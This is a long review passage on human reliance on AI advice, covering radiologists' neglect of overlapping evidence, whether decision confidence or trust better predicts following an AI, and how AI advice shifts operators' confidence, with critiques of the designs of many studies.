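These results mostly show undertrust as the model defines it, and they provide little evidence about correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which the model predicts harm. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. With so little overlap, workers who allowed for it and workers who ignored it would behave almost alike. The analysis ruled out complete neglect but could not determine how much of the overlap people took into account.

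The figure of a quarter also needs some caution. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often each model got a question right across up to 50 attempts. In 62% of cases, the model was right every time or wrong every time, which counts as overwhelming evidence. But workers saw only one response and couldn't know the model's record, so some of their apparent undertrust may have been reasonable caution.

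A simulation supports this reading. The researchers replaced workers' choices with a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the real workers, and overall accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

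### Do radiologists ignore the overlap?

Overlap should matter more in radiology, where the person and the AI look at the same image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and the rest were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, stating the probability of each abnormality and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, both or neither. The standard for a correct answer was the averaged opinion of five chest radiology specialists.

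The AI, an academic model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help them.

The average included both gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that there was no abnormality. When it gave a probability in the middle of the range, radiologists made more wrong decisions with it than without it. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there. Part of this difference between radiologists could arise without AI, because people who give an extreme estimate on one reading tend to give a less extreme one on the next. That tendency does not explain the losses at mid-range AI probabilities, because the researchers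 grouped those cases by the AI's prediction.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain these losses. A radiologist who merely underweights good evidence moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she should still gain something. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested whether radiologists also ignored the overlap, using an equation of the form

log-odds with AI = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds without AI).

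In one version, "AI's evidence" meant everything that someone who had not seen the X-ray could learn from the AI's prediction. In the others, it meant only what the prediction added to the radiologist's own reading. The first version fitted far better, which suggests that radiologists treated the AI as an independent source. In that version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they also gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement.

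These two mistakes can combine. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist examines a faint shadow, decides it is harmless and puts the probability of the abnormality at 5%. The AI's estimate is 30%. That is three times the base rate, so on its own it counts as evidence for the abnormality, and under the fitted weights she would move to about 10%. But if the AI's estimate comes from the shadow she has already dismissed, it gives her no new information. She should stay at 5%, so moving to 10% is too far even though it gives the AI little weight.

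The researchers also identified cases where the AI's prediction pointed one way by itself and the other way after accounting for the radiologist's own reading. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the two will update in the wrong direction on these cases. In these cases, radiologists' estimates were about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict with AI than without it. In cases where ignoring the overlap should have done no harm, their estimates were about 10 points closer with AI.

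The radiologists' opinions of the AI do not explain these mistakes. In a final survey, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice. The questions were not a proper trust scale, but the answers show that people can think well of a system, give its advice little weight and still be misled by it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

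This is better evidence about trained operators than ChatBench provides, but it has limits. The test of overlap used only the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI, and it was not preregistered. It compared ignoring overlap completely with allowing for it correctly, and many radiologists may do something in between. Radiologists also differed from one another, and 48% improved with AI on average.

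### Does the explanation hold elsewhere?

The conclusion that radiologists neglect overlap depends on the equation used to model how they combine evidence, and another experiment suggests that people may not combine it that way. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost certain of. The type of equation used for the radiologists predicts small changes in that case and larger ones when people are undecided. Two other models fitted the participants' average responses better, even when the researchers dropped the assumption that people ignore overlap. But the participants were lay people who saw only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", whereas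 the radiologists saw probabilities. The finding that AI made radiologists worse when it was uncertain also does not depend on which equation is right.

Attitudes matter more in some tasks. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring compares the radiologists with fact-checkers from another of his experiments. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true. Their main mistake was to overestimate their own information, whereas the radiologists judged theirs about right and underestimated the AI's. Moehring suggests that years of practice had taught the radiologists how far to rely on their own reading of an X-ray. If so, experiments with lay people may exaggerate how often overconfidence leads trained operators to reject good advice.

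Self-assessment seems to matter even among radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues report that a later study, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. Anyone who attributes errors only to information and design would have to explain this difference, since the radiologists all used the same AI.

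Radiologists may also use AI differently as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may just have given it more weight. In Kong and colleagues' model, giving the AI more weight without becoming more aware that its information overlaps with one's own makes double-counting worse.

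## Does confidence predict the use of AI advice better than trust?

When an AI's answer differs from a baggage screener's, she either switches to it or keeps her own. If her choice depends mainly on how much she trusts the AI, a researcher who has measured that trust should predict her choice only slightly better by also measuring her confidence in her first answer. The reverse should be true if her choice depends mainly on confidence.

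A statistical model can test both claims at once:

log-odds of switching = *a* + *b*_T × trust + *b*_C × confidence

Here, "confidence" means how sure she is of her first answer before she sees the advice, and *a* is a baseline. Trust adds to the prediction if *b*_T stays above zero when confidence is also in the model, and confidence adds to it if *b*_C stays below zero when trust is also in the model. Few researchers have fitted a model like this. Most of those who came close measured self-confidence, past performance or attitudes to AI in general.

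### Comparing people and comparing cases

The answer also depends on whether researchers compare people or cases. Suppose the AI contradicts two screeners on ten bags each. Each screener was 50% sure of two of her answers, 60% sure of another two, and so on up to 90%. The first trusts the AI a good deal and switches to its answer whenever her confidence is 70% or lower, which happens on six bags. The second trusts it less and switches only when her confidence is 50%, which happens on two.

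Both screeners have an average confidence of 70%. A researcher who had only each person's average confidence would conclude that trust predicts switching and confidence does not. A researcher who had a confidence rating for every bag would find that confidence predicts on which bags each screener switches, while trust predicts on how many. Studies that compare people therefore tend to find that trust is the better predictor.

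### Studies of self-confidence

Chong and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of attitude in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. According to Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's advice in every group. Some people also blamed themselves for a poor AI's mistakes and kept relying on it. "Confidence" here meant self-confidence, so the finding is more relevant to Lee and Moray's rule, which compares trust with self-confidence, than to decision confidence.

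In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers measured "self-confidence" by counting correct answers in five practice rounds with feedback. This measures past performance, since participants never rated how sure they were of their ability or of their answer about any particular aircraft. When the advice came from an AI, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on more than 25% of trials, compared with 18% for people who got all five right.

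The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted skilled and unskilled participants about equally often. Fewer disagreements with the AI therefore do not explain why the skilled participants switched less. But the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5, so many of the differences in score were probably due to luck. A lucky score may still have made people more self-confident, but there is no way to check without confidence ratings.

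This experiment's evidence on trust is unclear. Horowitz and Kahn measured trust with seven statements about AI in general, such as whether it is exciting or sinister, and concluded that more trusting people switched more. Yet in all four of their regressions that include attitudes to AI, the coefficient on those attitudes is negative, and statistically reliable in only one. Either people with more favourable attitudes switched slightly less once the analysis accounted for their background in AI, or the scale in those regressions runs in the opposite direction.

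Patton compared trust and self-confidence more directly. In her third experiment, 86 people recruited online tried to spot a hostile ship among 2, 15 or 28 ships on a screen. After practising with and without an aid that highlighted suspicious ships, they could choose on each trial whether to turn it on. They rated their trust and self-confidence after each block of these trials. Use of the aid correlated at −0.28 with self-confidence, 0.12 with trust, and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence.

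In a model with both ratings, each predicted use of the aid, self-confidence more strongly. When Patton added the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use but trust no longer did. This is close to the comparison needed to test the two views, but participants were deciding whether to turn on an aid before they had an answer of their own to defend. Which rating predicted use better also depended on difficulty. With 28 ships, trust had a correlation of 0.31 with use and self-confidence only −0.09, perhaps because most people had little self-confidence left at that level.

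### Confidence in the decision itself

*Why not both?* comes closer to testing decision confidence. Online workers in the study rated their confidence in each of their salary predictions before they saw the model's answer. The researchers had chosen 56 cases, half that people tended to be sure about and half that people tended to be unsure about. Each worker saw eight of each kind.

Workers said they relied on the model 7.8% less in cases where people tended to be sure, but they trusted its predictions 5% more. This is hard to explain if reliance simply follows trust. The probable reason is that workers were rating their trust in each individual prediction. In an easy case, the prediction usually matches what the worker already thinks, so she trusts it but doesn't need it.

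Trust was still related to the use of advice. On trials where workers switched to the model's answer, their trust ratings were 5.5% higher than on other trials, while their reliance ratings were 33% higher. Workers gave both ratings after their final answer, so they may have trusted the model's answer more because they had just adopted it.

The paper also warns that ignoring human confidence can distort results. In the condition that showed the model's prediction and confidence score, help from the model improved accuracy overall. When the researchers split the trials by whether the model's score was high or low, neither half showed a reliable improvement. When they also split the trials by human confidence, accuracy clearly improved where the worker was unsure and the model's score was high. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses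 within its parts. A simpler explanation is that each half had fewer trials, which makes any real effect harder to detect. Still, an analysis without human confidence would have missed where the benefit occurred.

This experiment is a limited test of whether confidence predicts switching better than trust does. The main analysis compared types of case instead of using each worker's ratings, so it can't separate the effect of being unsure from the effect of a difficult case. The researchers also did not fit a model that predicts switching from trust and confidence together.

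### Dermatologists

The best evidence on experts comes from Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience, mostly through the professional association in Germany. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" (0) to "definitely malignant" (100). They then saw an AI's rating beside the slider and could adjust their own. The AI was wrong on five randomly chosen images, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

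The researchers measured use of the advice as

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating)/(AI's rating − first rating).

A dermatologist who starts at 70, sees the AI's 83 and moves to 76.5 has gone halfway to the AI's number, which is a weight of 0.5. The actual average weight was only about 0.1.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more gave its advice more weight, but differences in trust explained only 5.8% of the differences in weight. Those who were more confident in their first ratings gave it less. Confidence did not change the strength of the link between trust and advice use. The test statistic for a model with trust, confidence and the interaction between them implies that it explained about 8% of the differences. Confidence therefore seems to have added about two percentage points to what trust explained. (The paper gives larger shares for several analyses, up to 25%, but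 its own test statistics imply figures between 4% and 8%.)

On these figures, trust predicted the use of AI advice slightly better than confidence did, but neither predicted it well. The comparison was between dermatologists, so it could not show whether each of them followed the AI on the images she was unsure about. The dermatologists also rated their trust at the end, when their experience of following or rejecting the AI could have affected it.

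Küper and colleagues also inferred confidence from the ratings, counting a rating as confident if it was within 20 points of either end of the scale. They did not ask the dermatologists how sure they were. This is a problem because if a dermatologist rates a lesion at 95 and the AI rates it at 80, they agree that it is malignant, so she has no reason to move the slider. Her weight of advice is then zero, as if she had ignored the AI. This is more likely to happen with ratings near the ends of the scale, so the way the researchers calculated the two measures could produce part of the link between high confidence and low use of advice.

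### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who were training for a job where such advice matters. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice on 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so on 9.0%.

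General trust in AI cannot explain this gap, because the two groups had almost the same average trust score (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1). Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on 870 of the easier trials in which the AI was wrong, and found that cadets were less likely to follow the advice, but neither trust in AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds made a reliable difference.

The result for practice accuracy is hard to interpret because the regression appears to include trials where a person's first answer was already wrong and therefore matched the AI's. Skilled people are right more often at first, so wrong advice contradicts them more often and gives them more chances to be misled. This could hide a greater reluctance among skilled people to switch to the AI's answer.

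The difference between the groups may come from military training or education about AI, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets are also future officers without long experience of operating such systems. The most important limitation for this question is that participants did not rate their confidence in each identification. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore could not tell whether a cadet who rejected correct advice distrusted the AI or was sure of her first answer.

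### Following advice and following the right advice

A measure that predicts well whether people follow AI advice may not predict whether they follow it when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured "appropriate reliance", which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The review concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people can do this.

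The dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI was right, but also more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. Trust was associated with a general willingness to follow its advice, which helps or harms depending on how good the advice is.

Raees and Papangelis have the same doubt about confidence ratings, so their review does not clearly support the confidence view. Eight of the 22 experiments collected confidence ratings, and at least five used a trust questionnaire. The review classifies these measures but does not combine their results to test which better predicts the use of AI advice. Participants were novices in 20 of the experiments, so its findings may not hold for people who know the task well.

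Confidence looked somewhat more useful than trust for predicting how the dermatologists used AI advice. More confident dermatologists were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, but no less likely to accept correct advice when they had been wrong. Their confidence was also higher when they were more accurate, which would explain why it protected them from wrong advice. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this protective effect, because someone who starts near the end of the scale has further to move before her answer counts as wrong.

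### The case for trust

Trust does predict use in several studies, including the one with dermatologists. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment with quality inspectors, trust predicted how often people followed "pass" cues, while their earlier confidence did not. Patton also cites studies in which trust helped to explain why people use reliable automation more.

Trust may matter most when people decide whether to use a system at all. In Patton's first experiment, 150 students could turn on an aid at two points in a simulated warehouse task. Those who never used it trusted it less than the others did, but students who used it once trusted it about as much as those who used it twice. Self-confidence, by contrast, was highest among students who never used the aid, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it twice. This suggests that people need a minimum of trust before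 they will use a system, but that extra trust makes little difference. Patton points out that everyone in her third experiment had to work with the aid before they had a choice, whereas the owner of a self-driving car might never turn on the automation because she doesn't trust it.

The aircraft survey shows a similar pattern. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, made people with above-average trust in AI switch more often but made little difference to those with below-average trust. The cadets also responded to this description, switching on 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had extensive testing and training and on 4.6% when it did not. Trust could explain this if the description raised the cadets' trust in that particular adviser, but nobody measured whether it did.

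The usual experimental design may also favour confidence as a predictor. On the trust view, a trusting operator makes errors mainly because she checks less. In Patton's review, trust had an average correlation of −0.31 with how much people monitored automation, about twice as strong as its correlation of 0.15 with use, though the monitoring figure comes from only two samples, of 35 and 6 people. But in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants could give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which makes everyone look at the evidence first, however much they trust the system. At a real checkpoint, the red frame appears with the image, and a trusting screener may never form her own view.

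Random noise in a questionnaire can make trust seem to predict less than it does, but correcting for this makes little difference in these studies. The dermatologists' trust scale had an internal consistency of 0.9, where 1 would mean no noise. Researchers can correct a correlation for noise in one measure by dividing it by the square root of that measure's consistency. This raises trust's correlation with the weight of advice from about 0.24 to 0.24/√0.9 = 0.25, and the share of variation it explains from 5.8% to 6.4%. Patton's trust scale was nearly as consistent (0.87), and the same correction would raise her correlation from 0.12 to 0.13.

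A more convincing complaint is that a questionnaire can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. The aircraft surveys were about AI in general, and someone who finds AI sinister may still accept that it can recognise the shape of a wing. The dermatologists rated the system they had just used, but each gave a single rating for all 24 images. Patton also asked people whether the automation was better than them at the task. Their answers had a correlation of 0.17 with use, not much higher than the 0.12 for her trust scale, but this question, too, was about the task as a whole.

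Studies have therefore not fairly tested whether confidence or trust better predicts the use of AI advice. Researchers have seldom measured trust case by case, which is necessary if trust varies with the kind of bag. They have measured confidence case by case more often, but then averaged it, inferred it from a slider or replaced it with case difficulty.

### A test that would settle it

The table shows how far each study was from the comparison that the two views require.

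| Study | Confidence | Trust | Quality of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why not both?* | Rated for each decision, but analysed by type of case | Rated for each prediction, after the final answer | Right on 75% of the chosen cases |
| Küper and colleagues | Inferred from the slider for each decision | Rated once, at the end | Wrong on 5 of 24 images, chosen at random |
| Patton, third experiment | Self-confidence, rated after each block of choices | Rated after each block of choices | Not varied separately from difficulty |
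| Horowitz and Kahn | Score in practice rounds | Attitudes to AI in general | Right or wrong at random |
| Kahn and colleagues | Score in practice rounds | Attitudes to AI in general | Right or wrong at random |

A better experiment would use trained screeners and collect confidence and trust ratings on every trial. The screener would look at an image, give her answer and rate her confidence in it. She would then rate how much she trusts the AI with an image like this one, see its verdict and give her final answer. The trust rating should come before the verdict because a later rating may only reflect whether the AI agreed with her.

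To test whether low confidence leads people to take AI advice, a study would have to vary the quality of the advice independently of how difficult the images are. Suppose a screener is right on 70% of 1,000 bags and the AI on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 380 bags, and she is wrong on 240 of those, or 63%, compared with 30% of all bags. People tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so most disagreements would involve answers she already doubted. If she switched to the AI's answer, it might be because she was unsure or because she looked again and saw that the AI was right.

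To separate these explanations, the researchers could simulate several systems that are right on 50%, 70% or 90% of bags, with each system's errors spread evenly over easy and hard images. They would then analyse right and wrong advice separately. Because screeners choose only between "clear" and "reject", a first answer that wrong advice contradicts must have been right, and a screener who switches gives up a correct decision. The researchers could test whether trust, confidence or both predicted these switches, using the model at the start of this section with a separate baseline for each screener.

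Researchers should fit the model on some of the images and test its predictions on the rest, so that they don't mistake a fit to noise for predictive power. If confidence improved those predictions and trust added nothing, that would be evidence against the trust view, at least for advice that arrives after a first answer. The opposite result would contradict the main claim of the confidence view. Because trust may also act by changing how carefully screeners check the image, researchers should show the image and the verdict together on a random share of trials and record how long the screener searches the image before she answers.

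## Does AI advice change how sure operators are?

An AI's verdict is evidence, so it should change how sure an operator is. Researchers disagree about whether it changes her confidence more than the evidence warrants. If it raises her confidence too much, she becomes surer without becoming more accurate, and she has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

Suppose the baggage screener judges 70% of bags correctly and is 70% sure of each answer. Her system judges 80% correctly, and its errors are unrelated to hers. If the system agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 90%. If it disagrees, she should switch to its answer and be 63% sure. They agree on 62% of bags, so her accuracy and her average confidence in her final answers should both rise from 70% to 80%. A rise in confidence is therefore not a problem if accuracy rises equally. It needs another explanation if accuracy rises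 less, or if she becomes surer of her own answers before seeing the system's.

### Drift towards the AI's confidence

People who make decisions together tend to become similarly confident, an effect known as confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also happens when people work with an AI. In the study, 270 online workers in the United States used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 predictions, and its confidence scores averaged 80.4%. The paper calls its measure "self-confidence", but the workers rated their confidence in each prediction, so it is decision confidence averaged over 40 decisions.

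The AI had one of three roles: it gave advice, acted as a partner whose answer counted if its confidence was higher than the worker's, or made the decision while the worker watched. In all three, workers gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's.

During the 40 predictions with the AI, the gap between the workers' average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations. This change did not differ reliably between arrangements, so the confidence of people who only watched the AI decide seems to have moved toward the AI's about as much as that of people who took its advice. When the workers went back to working alone, the gap was still 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Confidence moved less among the half of the workers who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by the last stage it was no longer reliably closer to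 the AI's than at the start.

The workers gave these ratings before the AI's answer, so they had no evidence from the AI about the case in front of them. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%. Nothing about the individual cases justified the change in confidence.

Workers may still have judged their general ability by how often they agreed with the AI. When the AI gave advice, at least 69% of their first answers matched its answers. The AI was right 80% of the time, so this much agreement would imply that workers were right about 82% of the time if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. They were much less accurate than that, so they probably shared many of its mistakes. Workers who overlooked this could take the agreement as evidence of skill, which is a form of correlation neglect. Their confidence would then move towards 82%, close to the AI's 80%. This explanation is an inference from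 the paper's figures. Li and colleagues suggest instead that people imitate the AI's confidence. In either case, feedback would weaken the drift because it shows people how often they are wrong.

The AI also may not have caused all of the drift. No group worked without AI throughout, and 245 of the 270 workers were less confident than the AI while they worked with it. Growing familiarity with the task could have raised their confidence towards 80% by itself. Li and colleagues point out that some very confident workers became less confident, but people with extreme averages in one stage tend to be closer to the middle in the next anyway. Confidence moved back slightly after the AI was removed, which is better evidence that the AI had some influence.

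The effect on calibration depended on how a worker's confidence compared with their accuracy and with the AI's confidence. Among the 201 workers who were overconfident but less confident than the AI while working with it, those closer to the AI's confidence were worse calibrated. This was almost inevitable, because moving up towards 80% took them further from their actual accuracy. Among the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, those closer to its confidence were better calibrated. The same was true, more weakly, of the 44 underconfident workers. In the first stage, more accurate workers were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was close to zero in the later stages, but a drop this small may be due to chance.

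When the AI gave advice, poorly calibrated workers missed more of its correct answers but also followed fewer of its wrong ones. Overconfidence in their own answers can therefore protect workers from errors caused by the AI, but it also leaves more of their own errors uncorrected. Poor calibration was associated with lower final accuracy, more strongly in the partner arrangement, where the more confident answer was chosen automatically.

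Workers who received advice also rated their confidence in their final answers, after seeing the AI's. On average, a worker's mean confidence in these answers was within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for first answers. This shift may have been justified, because final answers matched the AI's in 88% of cases and the AI was right in 80%, so confidence of about 80% was sensible. The workers do not seem to have had good grounds for their growing confidence in their first answers.

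### People who got advice and people who did not

Giving AI advice to some people and withholding it from others is a clearer way to test whether it changes their confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) did this in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* by having people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In their first study, 200 people in the United States could choose whether to see advice. Those who asked for it had been less confident in their own planning, and more confident in the AI, than those who declined. Comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the effects of advice with the reasons for seeking it.

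In the second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from GPT-4 or no advice. The researchers wrote the prompts and removed an important step from each of GPT-4's answers. The advice raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. People who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but often missed key information.

Their extra confidence may still have been partly justified, because a plan can improve overall even if it lacks one step. The participants also rated their confidence "in planning this event", which is a broader judgement than how likely one decision is to be correct. The film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues are easier to interpret because confidence more than doubled while accuracy fell.

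### When the system makes the choice

Some operators supervise a system that makes the decision itself. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) compared making a decision with carrying out a system's decision, using 34 volunteers in Paris. A cloud of dots moved left or right among other, randomly moving dots, and participants pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the direction themselves on "free" trials and had to press the key the system selected on "forced" trials. After each trial they rated from 1 to 8 how sure they were that the response had avoided the cloud, then learned whether it had.

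Participants worked with systems that were less accurate than they were, about as accurate, or more accurate.

| | Less accurate system | Equally accurate system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when the participant chose | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct answers when the participant chose | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| Confidence when the system chose | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Participants' confidence followed the system's reliability mainly when the system chose. On those trials they were rating the system's performance, not their own, so the ratings are not decision confidence. They are closer to a case-by-case judgement of how far the system could be relied on, and it was reasonable to be surer of a better system's choices. When participants chose for themselves, they could go by their own view of the dots, so the system's record mattered less.

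Control over the decision therefore seems to affect whose ability people consider when they judge how sure to be. The experiment does not show that people who lose control adopt the AI's confidence as their own. In the income experiment, the confidence of workers without control did not shift toward the AI's reliably more than that of workers who made the final decision.

Feeling in control is also different from feeling sure. Vantrepotte and colleagues measured the sense of control indirectly, by asking participants to estimate the delay between the key press and a sound. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they feel they caused the sound. By this measure, participants felt most in control with the least accurate system, although they were least sure of its choices.

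Feedback after every trial let participants learn how good each system was. Without feedback, a screener may have to judge a system by something else, such as how confident its advice sounds.

### How sure a machine seems

People tend to assume machines are surer than humans. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, showed this in seven online experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the basic version, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then judged how confident the agent had been. They believed they were watching either a person or a robot, but the same rules generated the answers and response times of both.

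Although participants took account of how hard each choice was, how fast the agent answered and whether it was right, they attributed more confidence to the machine than to a human. The difference remained when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz. It was smaller when the agents had to recognise emotions, a more subjective task. In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming changed what participants believed about the agents' ability and found that these beliefs helped to cause the difference, because people expect machines to be capable and capable agents to be confident.

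An observer can think that a machine is very confident and still know that it is wrong, so the confidence she attributes to it need not affect her own. It could when a system gives a verdict without a score. Suppose the screener is 70% sure that a bag is harmless, and the system clears it. If the system's true chance of being right about this bag is only 60%, her confidence should rise to 78%. If she assumes that the system is 90% sure and that this confidence is justified, hers will rise to 95%. A general belief about machines would then have made her too confident in this decision. Operators who know a system's record on different kinds of bag should be less prone to this mistake.

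### Confident and wrong

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, warn that a misleading AI can leave operators "confidently incorrect". Their 17 volunteers (average age 24) viewed a virtual landscape from a drone in poor light and judged whether objects on the ground were targets. A coloured frame around each object showed the AI's answer. One AI answered immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

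When the AI's verdict was wrong, the volunteers were right 50% of the time with the fast AI and 61% with the slow one. When the verdict was correct, they were right 87% and 90% of the time, respectively. Baker and colleagues suggest that the delay gave people time to form their own view. Greater trust in the more accurate AI would have produced the opposite pattern, because people would have followed more of its mistakes.

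The volunteers rated their confidence, but the paper reports only accuracy. The evidence on confidence comes from a companion paper, *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), which also tested 17 volunteers, on a similar task. When the AI was wrong and the light was poor, they were right about 44% of the time. They were right on only about 58% of decisions made with very high confidence, and on about 31% of those made with very low confidence.

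Confidence still separated right from wrong decisions slightly better than chance, so the paper's term for this, "metacognitive collapse", is too strong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.16, which corresponds to an area under the type 2 ROC curve of roughly 0.59. In simulated teams of eight, a majority vote was right 43% of the time, and weighting the votes by stated confidence raised this to 54%.

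These results also do not show that the AI distorted anyone's confidence, because they cover only trials on which the AI was wrong. In the earlier example, the screener's system is correct on 80% of bags, and her confidence in her final answers matches her accuracy perfectly across all bags. On the bags that the system gets wrong, she is always wrong too, but is 71% sure on average. She looks badly overconfident on those bags even though she has made the best possible use of the evidence. To find out whether the AI made the volunteers too sure, the researchers would have needed a group that worked without it.

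The brain-based measure uses electrical activity recorded from the volunteers' scalps, not what they say. Software learned to predict from these signals whether each object was a target. In the 2026 paper, when the AI was wrong, the software was right 70% of the time with the fast AI and 76% with the slow one, which was better than the volunteers themselves. In the 2025 paper, the most useful signals came mainly from sensors towards the back of the head, about 0.27 seconds after the frame appeared. Baker and colleagues conclude that the visual parts of the brain registered the object correctly even when the person then accepted the wrong verdict.

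If so, people can have evidence against the AI that neither their answer nor their confidence rating reflects. But the software's "confidence" is its own certainty about the object, not how sure the person felt. For the 2026 paper, the software also selected the range of response times in which each person's signals were easiest to tell apart, which could exaggerate its accuracy. The results need repeating with more people, and with drone operators who know their system.

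### When confidence falls or stays the same

AI advice can also make people less sure. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each of 440 people had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other player had given, rated their confidence and saw what they believed was an AI's estimate. The researchers always set this estimate above or below the person's prediction.

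Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the AI's estimate. This pattern would be justified if the advice were genuine, because someone who keeps her answer has new evidence against it. Someone who moves towards the AI's answer gains its support, but she may still be less sure than she was at first.

The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from asking the same question twice. It also cannot show whether confidence fell too far, because the estimate contained no real information and participants could not have known that. Salvador points out that people who became less sure did not necessarily give worse answers.

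A much smaller experiment found an effect in the same direction. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports on 14 adults who judged the direction of moving dots. They were less confident when they believed their partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person. The experiment compared two kinds of partner, so it does not show whether people with a computer partner were less sure than people working alone.

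*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable change in confidence when people had AI advice on parole decisions. In the study, 48 members of the US public decided whether to grant or deny parole. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart about the AI's possible bias. Average confidence was 16.60 alone, 16.36 with the AI and 16.46 with the chart. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

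The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so they gave participants no information and no reason to change their confidence. Participants may have noticed this, since they agreed with the AI on only 59% of decisions, and ignoring it would have produced about 50% agreement. But Daish and colleagues report only average confidence, so if people became surer when the AI agreed with them and less sure when it did not, the two changes would have partly cancelled out. With 48 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

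People may respond too little to good advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports two experiments in which 89 participants used advice from seven artificial advisers less than they should have, especially when the adviser was good. These results concern the use of advice, not confidence, but people who give good advice too little weight will probably also gain too little confidence when it agrees with their own judgment.

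### What might separate these cases

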